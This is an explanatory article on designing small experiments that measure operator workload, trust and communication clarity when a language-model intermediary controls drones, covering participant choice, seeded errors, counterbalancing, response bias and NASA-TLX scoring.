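# Human trust and workload in AI-mediated drone control: what small studies can and cannot show

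## How people control drones through an AI

In AI-mediated drone control, a person (the operator) gives orders in ordinary language, and an AI system (the AI intermediary) turns them into flight commands and reports back on what the drones are doing. The intermediary is often a large language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text that can write both prose and computer code. Military planners and disaster-response researchers hope an intermediary will let one person manage many drones without being overloaded. To test this, researchers usually have a few people run a mission with the system and then rate how demanding the work felt, how much they trusted the AI and how clear its messages were. With only six or eight raters, the value of the results depends a lot on how the researchers set up the comparison and how much they conclude from it.

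### From one drone to many

A person flying one drone by hand watches the aircraft or its video feed and constantly corrects its course, which leaves little attention for anything else. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, notes that US civil rules bar one person from controlling more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, even the smallest military drone can need a crew of up to six to control and maintain it, unless it follows a pre-programmed path.

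An autopilot can do much of the steering. It is firmware on the drone's flight-control board that keeps the aircraft stable and carries out commands such as "fly to this coordinate". The operator then plots a route as a series of points, called waypoints, and watches the drone, stepping in when needed. Engineers call this supervisory control, which Sheridan and Hennessy's workshop report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, defines as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically.

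*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) summarises the classic account that the number of drones one supervisor can handle depends on how long a drone can go unattended and how long it takes to service. If each drone can fly alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one supervisor can handle about five.

That estimate assumes that drones need regular attention from an operator, and some now hardly do. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) had working pilots at the delivery company Wing supervise simulated drones, first with 27 to 31 in the air on average and later with about 76. They found no statistically significant difference in overall workload and wrote that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. With only six pilots, the study could easily have missed a real difference,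 so it can't support such a strong conclusion. Still, the finding is plausible for drones that handle most surprises without human help.

An operator who supervises several drones through maps and menus still has to plan a route for each. The AI intermediary removes that step. In the system that Sautenkov and colleagues built, the operator writes one sentence, such as a request to check some houses because one may be on fire, and the software plans routes for up to five drones.

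### One order, out and back

Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan give an example order in *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution*. Three drones, Red, Yellow and Blue, are searching an area, each following its own numbered waypoints. The operator wants Yellow back early and types "yellow come home, reassign 25-28 to blue".

The operator's program puts these words into a prompt, the text it sends to the language model. The prompt also includes the current state of the drones, the conversation so far, background on the mission, the rules, and a list of the functions that the model may call, with examples. The model (OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is old by the standards of late 2026) replies in JSON, a strict text format that other programs can read. The prompt allows it to return only a list of commands, a request for clarification or an answer to a question. For this order,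 it returns two commands: returnToLaunch for Yellow, and reallocateWaypoints to reassign points 25 to 28 to Blue.

Ordinary software then runs the two functions and sends the resulting commands to the drones over MAVLink. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes MAVLink as the standard messaging protocol between ground stations and aircraft. Yellow turns toward its launch point, and Blue adds four waypoints to its route. The autopilots fly both drones, and the language model plays no part in keeping them in the air.

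The same link carries position, battery level and flight mode back to the ground. The operator sees these on a status panel and a map, and reads the intermediary's messages in a chat window. The chat and the map can conflict. Ramos Silva and Burke traced some failed missions to status reports that described the whole mission when the software tracked only individual legs. The language models acted on those reports as given.

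Ramos Silva and Burke treat the language model as an "untrusted commander". Their server checks every command before passing it on, requires confirmation for dangerous ones and enforces a geofence, a boundary that the aircraft may not cross. These checks cannot catch a wrong command that stays within the limits. If the operator had typed Blue and the model had output Red, the command would still have been well formed and inside the fence. Sautenkov and colleagues found a less obvious error in an early prototype, where one language model rescaled the waypoint coordinates without warning and shifted every route.

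### What the operator still has to do

Someone has to check that the AI's plan matches what the operator intended. An essay hosted by HFES, the professional society for human factors research, divides supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. The AI does most of the programming, and the other tasks stay largely with the operator.

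Planning means choosing the goal and its limits, such as which area to search and which drone to spare. Before launch, the operator can check the routes on the map and catch a bad one. The operator checks again when results arrive, which can be a lot of work. In the simulations by Sautenkov and colleagues, the median mission returned 37 camera frames for the operator to review, and in a typical wildfire mission only a little over half of the frames showed the fire.

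The operator must also notice faults and, at worst, take over a drone. In one live flight by Ludwig and colleagues, a drone missed its final waypoint in the wind, so its automatic return did not start and a person had to override it. In two other flights, the software did not accept control after takeoff, and the operator tried repeating the command. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, a book chapter, likens supervisory control to working through "a talented assistant", which turns the human mainly into a monitor. The human must then work out what state the system is in before stepping in.

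### Workload, trust, reliance, calibration and clarity

Suppose the order about Yellow goes through and the chat window shows "Blue is handling 25 to 28". Blue has only added the four points to its route, and its battery will run low after point 26. The operator takes the message to mean that Blue has already searched all four, and turns to something else.

Perceived workload is a person's own report of how demanding a task felt, though researchers disagree about what else the concept includes. This operator typed one line and read one line, and would rate the workload low. Trust is the operator's attitude that the system will help achieve the goal in an uncertain situation, and here it is high. Reliance is what the operator does with the system's output, such as accepting, checking or overriding it. This operator accepted the message without looking at the map. A different operator might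 doubt the intermediary but accept the same message because another drone needed attention, which would be high reliance with low trust.

Trust calibration is how closely trust matches what the system can do. If one in five handovers like this one fails and the operator expects none to fail, trust is poorly calibrated, even on days when everything works. Communication clarity is how easily and correctly the operator understands the AI's messages. The operator misread this message even though it was easy to read.

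A questionnaire at the end of the mission would show low workload, high trust and clear messages, even though points 27 and 28 had not been searched.

### Why the measurements matter now

On 13 January 2026 the US Department of War opened a contest for intermediaries of this kind, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, with up to $100 million in awards. Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the department's own statement, describes technology that translates a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into actions by machines. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed one of the sponsoring groups, asked for orders in plain language instead of menus, and said the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why.

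Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* reports that each drone needs at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks, which the contest aims to change. The contest's guidance requires entries to show operators when radio contact is poor, "preventing false assumptions of control". At least two successful entries included OpenAI's technology. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) describes a diagram from one of them that places OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machine.

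Reduced operator workload is both a selling point for the software and a criterion for judging it. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that when the department announced progress on 19 November, a Navy SEAL who helps run the program spoke of capabilities that "cut operator workload". According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, evaluators consider whether each entry reduced the operator's workload, and the department will publish results once the competition ends. The best performers go straight on to follow-on contracts, so judgements of workload will help decide what the military buys.

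Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey of the US Air Force's acquisition office was less optimistic when he spoke on 1 December about Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. He said that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators and warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). Proposals have ranged from three to eight of these drones per crewed fighter. The two officers may both be right, since a pilot in a cockpit and an operator at a ground station do different jobs, but neither claim can be settled without measuring workload.

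Recent diplomacy has made operators' trust in AI and reliance on it more important. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quoted Xi's call to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither government has explained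 what level of human participation would be enough. An operator who approves whatever the AI intermediary proposes is involved, but only minimally. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. An experiment can test whether a given operator does so.

### The vocabulary of an experiment

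Sautenkov and colleagues have so far tested their system only in simulation, without human participants. They plan a study that will compare one-sentence orders with plotting waypoints by hand, and measure planning time, workload and how many errors people catch. Each version that participants try is a condition, and the one used for comparison, here plotting by hand, is the baseline. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), participants rated their workload both in a baseline condition and with AI assistance, but the ratings of trust and communication clarity come only from the AI-assisted condition, so they have no baseline for comparison.

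Most such ratings use a rating scale, a row of numbers with a meaning at each end. Adams and colleagues had their pilots rate workload from 1 (exceptionally low) to 7 (exceptionally high), twice in every ten-minute task. Over two one-hour trials, each pilot completed 24 rounds of ratings, for a total of 144, but the sample was still six people.

In a within-subject design, each participant tries every version. This matters a great deal in small groups because people use rating scales differently. If an easygoing operator who rates everything 2 flies only with the AI, and an anxious operator who rates everything 6 flies only without it, the AI appears to cut workload by four points. If both fly both ways, each operator's two ratings are equal and the apparent effect disappears. The drawback is a possible order effect, in which the order of the versions changes the results, for example through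 practice or fatigue. All the pilots in the Wing study flew the busiest condition second, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of more drones from that of an hour's practice.

Studies like these tend to be small for practical reasons. The systems are prototypes, and testing them in the air is expensive. Ludwig and colleagues made four live flights, each of which needed three drones and a safety pilot for each drone. Experts are also scarce. Adams and colleagues drew on certified pilots whom Wing had trained, and each spent at least four and a half hours on two sessions and the break between them. Seven pilots took part, but wrong simulator settings spoiled one pilot's results, leaving six.

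*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes a test of a language-model interface for drone swarms with 18 volunteers. After each trial, they filled in NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a workload questionnaire with six rating scales. The researchers compared experts with non-experts, under fully manual control and with the language-model interface. They were right to separate the groups, because a beginner who finds manual flying exhausting may welcome help that a trained pilot would hardly notice.

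## Choosing the participants, the mission and the comparison

Beginners and trained pilots can judge the same AI intermediary very differently, so researchers have to decide whose opinion they need before they design the rest of the study.

### Who takes part

Suppose workload is rated from 0 to 100. A beginner rates plotting waypoints 70 and the AI condition 40, while a licensed drone pilot rates them 35 and 30. Four such beginners and three such pilots would have an average saving of about 19 points, although each beginner saves 30 and each pilot saves 5. Baseline ratings that fall into two clusters are a warning sign of this problem.

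Students are the easiest people to recruit. In *Some Whys and Hows of Experiments in Human–Computer Interaction*, Hornbæk (2013) cites a sample of studies from a leading conference, about half of which used students. Students tend to have stronger cognitive skills than other adults and to follow authority more readily, which can be a problem in a study of whether people will overrule an AI. Hornbæk still accepts student participants if the experience they lack would not change the result, as is the case for some tasks.

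Researchers may recruit gamers when pilots are scarce. In *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators’ accuracy and confidence of decisions*, Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues (2017) compared 15 gamers with 15 private pilots, 15 professional pilots and 15 people with neither background. Everyone supervised the same 33-minute simulated cargo flight, which paused 21 times for a decision. Participants had 45 seconds to choose among three options, which always included leaving the automation in control and taking over by hand, and they rated their confidence in each choice. On average, the professionals picked the best option 15.7 times out of 21, the gamers 14.8 times and the people with neither background 13.5 times. These differences were not statistically significant, though a study with groups of 15 could easily miss a real difference of two decisions. Confidence differed more clearly between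 the groups. Out of a possible 210 points, the professionals averaged 180 and the people with neither background 147. Measuring only confidence would have shown a large advantage for the professionals that their decisions did not clearly support. The gamers were 22 years old on average and the professionals 46, so flying experience may not explain all of the difference between those two groups.

At the other extreme, researchers can recruit the public online. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), participants watched a five-minute video, did a short practice round and then had to name the colour of a drone that had disappeared from a swarm. To continue past the practice round, they had to score at least 3 out of 7 and give workload ratings that varied. That rule screens out careless participants, but it also excludes an attentive person who found every practice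 episode equally easy. Such recruits can help answer a narrow question about how workload changes with the number of drones, but they can't stand in for someone who has to understand a search mission.

Emergency responders know the mission but don't always know the aircraft. A firefighter can judge whether the AI's report about a burning house is useful, but may never have plotted a waypoint, which will make the baseline look worse than it would with a pilot. The best choice for a small study is usually one kind of participant, recruited from the people who would do the job. Researchers should report each participant's flying hours and mission experience, because an average across seven people hides the differences between them.

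### What "up to 15 aircraft" meant

Researchers who keep going back to a few experts can learn a lot from them. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports four linked studies, three on drones and one on ground robots, with three to ten experts in each test. Nearly all the drone operators had years of experience with military drones. They worked in a simulated control room, and the researchers redesigned the displays between rounds to fix the problems operators had.

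In the first study, Porat and colleagues tested how many aircraft one person could supervise, which meant monitoring the aircraft's health, chiefly by checking a dozen or so readings such as those from the engine and the radio link. Five operators began with five aircraft and a paper checklist. Checking one aircraft took five minutes, finding the source of a fault took 13, and the operators said the work exhausted them in less than an hour. The researchers then made the software flag abnormal readings and show all the aircraft at once. Checking time fell to two minutes, and operators spotted most faults within about five seconds. When the researchers added aircraft one by one, operators felt they were losing control at the 17th. The researchers concluded that an experienced operator can supervise up to 15 aircraft efficiently.

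Even for monitoring, that number depended on how closely the operators looked. In the last round, the software graphed each reading over time, and operators usually found the source of a fault in under five minutes. They then managed at most ten aircraft, because diagnosing faults took up their attention.

The number of drones an operator could handle fell much further once operators had to run a mission. Ten experts tracked a moving vehicle and kept the camera locked on it 42% of the time with two linked drones, compared with 31% with one. The researchers then gave the same ten experts three drones and asked them to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven gave up before the end. In a later study with extra tools, operators with four drones felt lost, and some ignored the fourth. Porat and colleagues put the limit for controlling a mission at three aircraft.

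Anyone who quotes the figure of 15 for an AI intermediary should say what the operator's job is. If the AI plans the routes and the operator only reads status messages, the work resembles the monitoring task. An operator who also has to study the video and decide what to do next is closer to the experts who gave up. A drop from 13 minutes to under five is large enough to believe even with only five operators. The exact limit is much less certain, especially because all five were men aged 23 to 30 with similar military training.

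### Length, training and difficulty

A mission has to last long enough for the operators to settle into it. Porat and colleagues found that this took from two minutes, for a lone expert with two drones and extra tools, to 13 minutes, for a team of three. A five-minute mission would have ended while that team was still working out who was watching what. Some of the experts who gave up on three drones may also have still been settling in, since each of those scenarios lasted only four minutes.

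Short missions also end before anyone gets tired or bored. The paper checklist wore out Porat's experts within an hour, while teams of two called their mission so calm that it was boring. A rating taken after ten minutes would probably not have shown either effect.

Training participants needs as much care as designing the mission. In *FleetScape* (2026), which tests a mixed-reality display for controlling drone fleets, participants first learned the controls with three drones. They then practised with five, and the simulation froze three times so that they could answer questions about what was going on. Such questions measure situation awareness, which is the operator's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Without the second session, scores from the first real mission would partly have reflected participants' confusion about the questions.

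Equal training time is not always fair. Porat and colleagues gave their experts four practice runs with the pair of drones and only one with the single drone. That was sensible if the pair was new to them, but the extra practice may explain part of the pair's advantage. A better rule is to train everyone until they can complete a practice mission in each condition without help, and to report how long that took.

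If the mission is too easy, everyone rates the workload near the bottom of the scale, and the ratings can't show an improvement. This is called a floor effect, and the same problem at the top of the scale is called a ceiling effect. Two or three trial runs with people who will not take part in the study are usually enough to show whether ratings are bunching at one end.

### Planting mistakes

Supervision matters most when the AI is wrong or the plan changes, but a short mission may include no errors or changes of plan. If the AI intermediary gets one order in 20 wrong and each mission contains six orders, the chance that a given participant encounters no errors is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Across seven participants, the researchers can expect about two errors.

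In a mission without errors, an operator who checks every message against the map will finish with the same result as one who accepts everything unread, though the second will probably report a lower workload. High trust ratings don't distinguish the two either. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* reports a mean trust score of 4.64 for the AI and concludes that participants found its support dependable. Ratings can support that conclusion only if the AI had chances to fail and participants could see whether it did.

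Researchers plant mistakes, called seeded errors, to see whether operators catch them. Useful seeded errors are ones that software checks let through, such as sending Red when the operator named Blue. The error should be visible to anyone who looks at the map, because otherwise catching it depends on luck. It should occur at the same point in the mission for everyone, and most other orders should go through correctly, or participants will start to suspect every message. Researchers can also change the plan, for example by closing part of the search area halfway through, and watch whether the operator notices that the AI is still following the old route.

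The events also need to vary in difficulty. The cargo flight included 21 decisions, seven each at low, medium and high levels of danger. On average, participants chose the best option for 5.1 of the low-danger events, 5.3 of the medium and 4.3 of the high. If the flight had contained only the easier events, Wheatcroft and colleagues would have overestimated how well people supervise.

Planting errors makes the AI look less accurate than it is, which can contradict what researchers tell participants. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024), which examined studies of people making decisions with AI help, found that researchers often quote a model's accuracy from earlier tests and then show participants cases where its accuracy is different. If researchers tell participants that the AI is 95% accurate and it gets two of eight orders wrong, participants see 75% accuracy.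 An operator who then loses trust in the AI is reacting sensibly, and the researchers would be wrong to call it under-trust. They can describe the AI without giving a number, or they can plant errors at the true rate and make the mission much longer. In either case, they should tell participants about the planted errors afterwards.

### A fair comparison

The choice of baseline strongly affects how good the AI looks. Hornbæk warns against "straw man" comparisons, in which researchers test a new system against an outdated one. Making one person steer three drones by hand would be a straw man here, because nobody would run a mission that way. Plotting waypoints, the baseline Sautenkov and colleagues plan to use, is fairer if participants get a good planning program. Many of these programs can already fill an outlined area with a search route, and withholding that feature would unfairly favor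 the AI.

A confound is a difference between conditions other than the one under study. Suppose the AI condition comes with a new panel that lists each drone's battery, task and next waypoint, while operators in the baseline have to click on each drone for the same facts. Average workload falls from 60 to 45. Either the AI or the panel could have caused the drop, and the ratings would look the same. A third condition with the panel but no AI would help separate the two. If average workload there is 48, the panel accounts for 12 of the 15 points and the AI for three. However, every participant would have to complete a third mission, making the session longer and more tiring.

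Porat and colleagues' first redesign made two changes at once. It flagged abnormal readings and put all the aircraft on one screen. Checking an aircraft became three minutes faster, but we can't tell which change was responsible. A later redesign is easier to interpret. It gave each aircraft a single icon on the map and added an alert for straying off route. The time to notice a straying aircraft dropped from three minutes to five seconds while the other measures barely changed, so the alert is the likely cause.

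The comparison of teams with lone operators is also flawed, because only the lone operators received the extra tools. With three drones, the teams missed about 1% of the vehicles entering or leaving a building and the lone operators missed 3%. The researchers didn't test teams with the tools, or lone operators controlling three drones without them, so the study can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of having colleagues.

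Hornbæk suggests checking that both conditions offer the same information, training, instructions, time and hardware. Sometimes they can't all be the same. In one of Hornbæk's own studies, adding an overview beside a text meant either changing the line length or using more of the screen, and both could affect reading. When something has to differ, researchers should choose the difference that matters least and report it. Testing whole packages is fine for a buyer who is comparing two finished products and may not care which part helps, but researchers shouldn't credit the language model with the result.

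### Who goes first

Researchers using a within-subject design have to deal with practice, fatigue and carry-over, in which one condition changes how people handle the next. For example, an operator who catches the AI making a mistake in the first mission may check the map more often in the second. Researchers deal with practice and fatigue by counterbalancing, which means half the participants start with one condition and half with the other.

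The most even way to split seven people between the two mission orders is four to three. Suppose the AI makes no difference, but practice lowers the workload rating by 10 points in whichever mission comes second. The four people who start with the baseline will rate their workload 10 points lower with the AI, and the three who start with the AI will rate theirs 10 points higher with it. Averaged over all seven, the AI will falsely appear to reduce workload by about 1.4 points. If all seven had flown with the AI second, the false reduction would have been 10 points. Researchers can remove the 1.4-point error by averaging within each order first and then averaging the two results.

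Carry-over can bias the comparison even when equal numbers of people start with each condition. Suppose the AI makes no real difference. People who start with the baseline still rate the AI 10 points lower, but people who start with the AI rate the baseline only two points lower afterwards, perhaps because they never learned to plot routes well. The AI then appears to lower ratings by about four points on average.

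| AI rating minus baseline rating | Practice only | With uneven carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| Four people, baseline first | −10 | −10 |
| Three people, AI first | +10 | +2 |
| Plain average of all seven | −1.4 | −4.9 |
| Average of the two orders | 0 | −4 |

Comparing the two orders would in principle reveal the problem, but with four people in one order and three in the other, one unusual rater can create the pattern or hide it.

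Participants also need a different mission for each condition, or they will already know where the fire is. Two missions and two orders make four combinations. With seven participants, three combinations get two people each and the fourth gets only one. An eighth participant balances both the combinations and the orders. A spare participant is also useful in case a session goes wrong, as one did in the Wing study.

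Porat's five operators used every version of the health display in the same order, at least a month apart. The breaks let them start each version rested, but they were also more familiar with the task each time, so practice may explain some of the early improvement. Practice is less likely to explain the sudden drop in the time they took to notice a straying aircraft, because that time had not improved at all in the earlier rounds.

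### Novelty and the wish to please

People may rate the AI highly because it is new. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two items in each pair worked identically but looked different, and one was labelled "old" and the other "new". Up to 77% preferred the one labelled new, and ratings of the "new" search engine were up to 7.1% higher. With the chatbots, people gave ratings up to 11.6% higher to the one they preferred, rather than to the one labelled new. Performance differed less, but participants still made 9.7% fewer misses with the "new" mouse. People who were comfortable with technology also showed the effect.

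Calling a system "AI" can also change how people judge it. According to Ma and colleagues' summary, *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) found that people who believed a system had adaptive AI judged it differently even though it gave them no help. Participants in a drone study nearly always know which condition has the AI, so this belief could affect their ratings too.

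Participants often know who built the system they are testing. Psychologists call the cues that let participants guess what the researcher hopes to find demand characteristics. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*, measured the effect of such cues on 450 men in Bangalore, 250 of them auto-rickshaw drivers and 200 university students. An interviewer played a 21-second video clip on each of two identical phones and asked which looked better, or whether they looked the same.

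In the first experiment, 200 men compared identical clips on two phones, but the interviewer said that one phone used "my new player". That phone was preferred by 103 men, while 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference, a ratio of 2.5 to one in favour of the interviewer's phone. The ratio reached five to one (35 against 7) when a foreign interviewer spoke to rickshaw drivers through a translator.

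The second experiment, with the other 250 participants, made one clip visibly worse by cutting its resolution and halving its frame rate. Only 4 of 50 drivers preferred the bad clip when the interviewer claimed neither phone, but 27 of 50 did when the foreign interviewer claimed the phone playing it. Among students the number rose from 1 to 10. Many participants explained their choices in convincing detail, and one student praised the frame rate of a clip that was identical to the other. Dell and colleagues think these participants were sincere, so a persuasive interview comment is weak evidence that a system works.

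The Bangalore interviews lasted only two or three minutes, and a trained operator who has spent an hour on a mission has much more experience to base an answer on. The study also can't separate the effect of the interviewer's status from that of the translator. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites contrary evidence from a test with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the results. The two findings are compatible, because knowing what a researcher hopes for puts less pressure on participants than sitting opposite the person who built the system. Small drone studies are often more like the Bangalore interviews, especially when the developers run the sessions.

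Blinding, which hides from participants which version they are judging, is the most direct way to keep them from favouring one. In *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with drone or robot backgrounds rated anonymised clips of drones carrying out tasks. They couldn't tell which system they were rating, but they never operated one, so their ratings can't show how demanding it is to supervise. Operators who type orders in one condition and plot waypoints in the other will always know which is which. Researchers can still label two versions of the AI A and B without telling operators how they differ, and can hide the condition from whoever scores the recordings.

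A facilitator with no stake in the system can run the sessions from a script that describes both conditions in equally plain terms. Dell and colleagues mainly advise interviewers to distance themselves from the design under test. This removes the pressure to be polite to the inventor but not the appeal of new technology, and participants may still guess which condition the study is meant to favour.

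Politeness is less likely to inflate behavioural measures, such as whether the operator opened the map before approving a plan. Researchers can also let participants choose which version to use for a final mission, which has more consequences for them than ticking a box. But an operator who suspects that the study is about catching errors will check more than usual. According to *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024), researchers often leave these effects uncontrolled in studies with computers, particularly for performance, partly because they assume that computerised procedures are immune. Participants missed less often with the "new" mouse, which suggests that these procedures are not immune.

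Researchers can also describe the study truthfully but broadly, for instance as research on how people direct several drones, and ask participants at the end what they thought it was about. A large study can then exclude those who guessed correctly. If four out of seven guess correctly, excluding them would leave only three participants, so the most useful option is to report each person's answer next to their ratings.

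## Measuring perceived workload with questionnaires

Operators in small drone studies usually rate their workload on NASA-TLX soon after each mission. Researchers can score the same form in several ways, so a reader needs to know which method they used before comparing their result with anyone else's.

### What operators are rating

Hart and Staveland introduced the questionnaire in their 1988 chapter *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, which defines workload as the cost to a person of reaching a particular level of performance. By this definition, workload depends on the person as well as the task, so a beginner and a trained pilot can rate the same mission very differently.

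Researchers define workload in different ways. *Weight watchers* (Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the balance between a person's limited mental resources and the demands of the task. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), a review of workload research in human–computer interaction (HCI), cites a count of 68 definitions. Some cover only the task's demands, and others cover the person's effort. Researchers also disagree about whether workload is a real state of the operator or just a convenient name for whatever a particular questionnaire measures. Two good workload questionnaires should give similar results if workload is a real state, but they need not if it is only a name.

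Participants also have their own definitions of workload. Hart and Staveland point out that one person's rating may reflect how difficult the task was, while another's reflects how hard that person tried. An operator who types one sentence to the AI and then anxiously watches the map for four minutes could reasonably call the workload low, because there was little to do, or high, because the wait was stressful. Six separate questions make it easier to see which the operator meant.

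### Six ratings and 15 choices

Hart and Staveland chose the six scales using ratings from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation. They dropped fatigue because participants seemed to treat it as separate from workload, and stress because it overlapped with nearly everything else. They also merged mental and physical effort into one scale, a decision they call arbitrary. They then tested the scales on six men doing 13 tasks. Together, the six ratings accounted for 78% to 90% of the variation in a single rating of overall workload, depending on the type of task.

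The participant rates each scale by marking a line between two extremes, such as low and high. Hart and Staveland used an unmarked 12-centimetre line and converted the marks to numbers up to 100. The standard form now runs from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The participant also sees all 15 pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the participant picks it, from 0 to 5.

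Here are the answers of an imaginary operator who has just plotted waypoints for three drones.

| Scale | What the operator rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding and searching the task took | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure there was | 60 | 4 | 240 |
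| Performance | How successful the operator was, from 0 (good) to 100 (poor) | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Effort | How hard the operator had to work to do that well | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged the operator felt | 35 | 2 | 70 |
| Total | | 270 | 15 | 885 |

Dividing 885 by 15 gives a weighted score of 59. Many researchers skip the 15 choices and average the six ratings to get what they call the raw score, which here is 270 divided by 6, or 45. A researcher who kept only mental demand, effort and frustration would report 57.

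The same operator's answers could produce a score of 59 in one study and 45 in another if only one study weighted them, and a reader might think the first mission was more demanding. There is no standard correction for the gap between weighted and raw scores. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025), seven people who had just read a chart averaged 65 with weights and 52 without. In *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions* (Mansikka and Virtanen, 2026), fighter pilots averaged 47.0 with weights and 43.2 without.

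Using the same method in both conditions doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the same operator, with the same weights, then flies with the AI intermediary and rates mental demand 55, physical demand 10, temporal demand 30, performance 45, effort 50 and frustration 50. The AI has saved time, but the operator is less satisfied with the result and more irritated.

| Score | Plotting waypoints | With the AI | Reduction |
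|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted, six scales | 59 | 46 | 13 |
| Raw, six scales | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| Mental demand, effort, frustration | 57 | 52 | 5 |
| Mental demand, temporal demand, frustration | 55 | 45 | 10 |

Researchers who chose a scoring method after seeing these answers could report a reduction in workload of either 5 or 13 points. They should therefore choose the method before the first session and publish all six ratings for every participant, so that others can calculate whichever score they need.

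On the performance scale, a low number means good performance. Taylor (2026), in *Tipping the Scales*, a doctoral dissertation on how the design of NASA-TLX affects answers, found that this reversal contributes to confusion and wrong answers. If the operator in the first table had marked 70, thinking that a high number meant success, the raw score would have risen from 45 to almost 52. In a group of seven, that one mistake would move the average by about a point. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo suggest showing each scale's definition on the screen wherever its name appears. A facilitator can also ask participants to explain any odd performance ratings before they leave.

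### How often researchers change the form

Babaei and colleagues examined how researchers use the NASA-TLX questionnaire in papers at CHI, the leading conference on human–computer interaction. Of 270 papers from 2011 to 2020 that measured mental workload, only two used a different questionnaire. The team then closely read a random sample of 75 papers.

Fourteen of the 75 papers described altered scales, most often with seven or ten points. Five added scales, such as annoyance or fatigue. Twenty compared the scales individually without calculating an overall score. Six used only some of the six scales, and two used mental demand alone, perhaps because its name sounds like "mental workload". Only 16 papers made clear whether they had used weights (14 had not and two had), and only five mentioned whether participants answered on paper or on a computer. Some papers appear in more than one count,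 so the counts can't be added together. The sample is also small enough that the percentages could be off by about ten points, and Babaei and colleagues meant to find problems, not to measure exactly how common they are.

Readers can misread a workload score if a paper doesn't report where the scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 7, a rating of 4 is the midpoint, or 50 out of 100. A reader who assumes that the scale starts at 0 will convert it to 57.

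Babaei and colleagues also found 22 different terms for what the questionnaire was measuring, including "task difficulty" and "cognitive load". Cognitive load comes from research on learning and has its own questionnaires. A drone study that uses NASA-TLX and reports lower cognitive load is therefore reporting something the questionnaire was not designed to measure.

### One question instead of six

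Some researchers measure workload with a single rating, and the Bedford scale is a well-known example from aviation. Test pilots at the former Royal Aircraft Establishment in Bedford, England, developed it by adapting a scale for rating how an aircraft handles (Defense Acquisition Magazine, 2025). The pilot answers up to three yes-or-no questions about whether the task was possible, whether the workload was tolerable and whether it was satisfactory without reduction. The answers narrow the choice to a few ratings between 1 and 10, and the pilot chooses one. A rating of 3 means the pilot had enough spare capacity for all desirable additional tasks, while a 4 means the pilot had too little to attend to them easily.

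The Bedford scale suits trained pilots and questions about spare capacity, such as whether an operator with three drones could also handle a fourth or answer the radio. It suits beginners less well because they may not know which additional tasks a real mission would involve. It also does not show why the workload was high.

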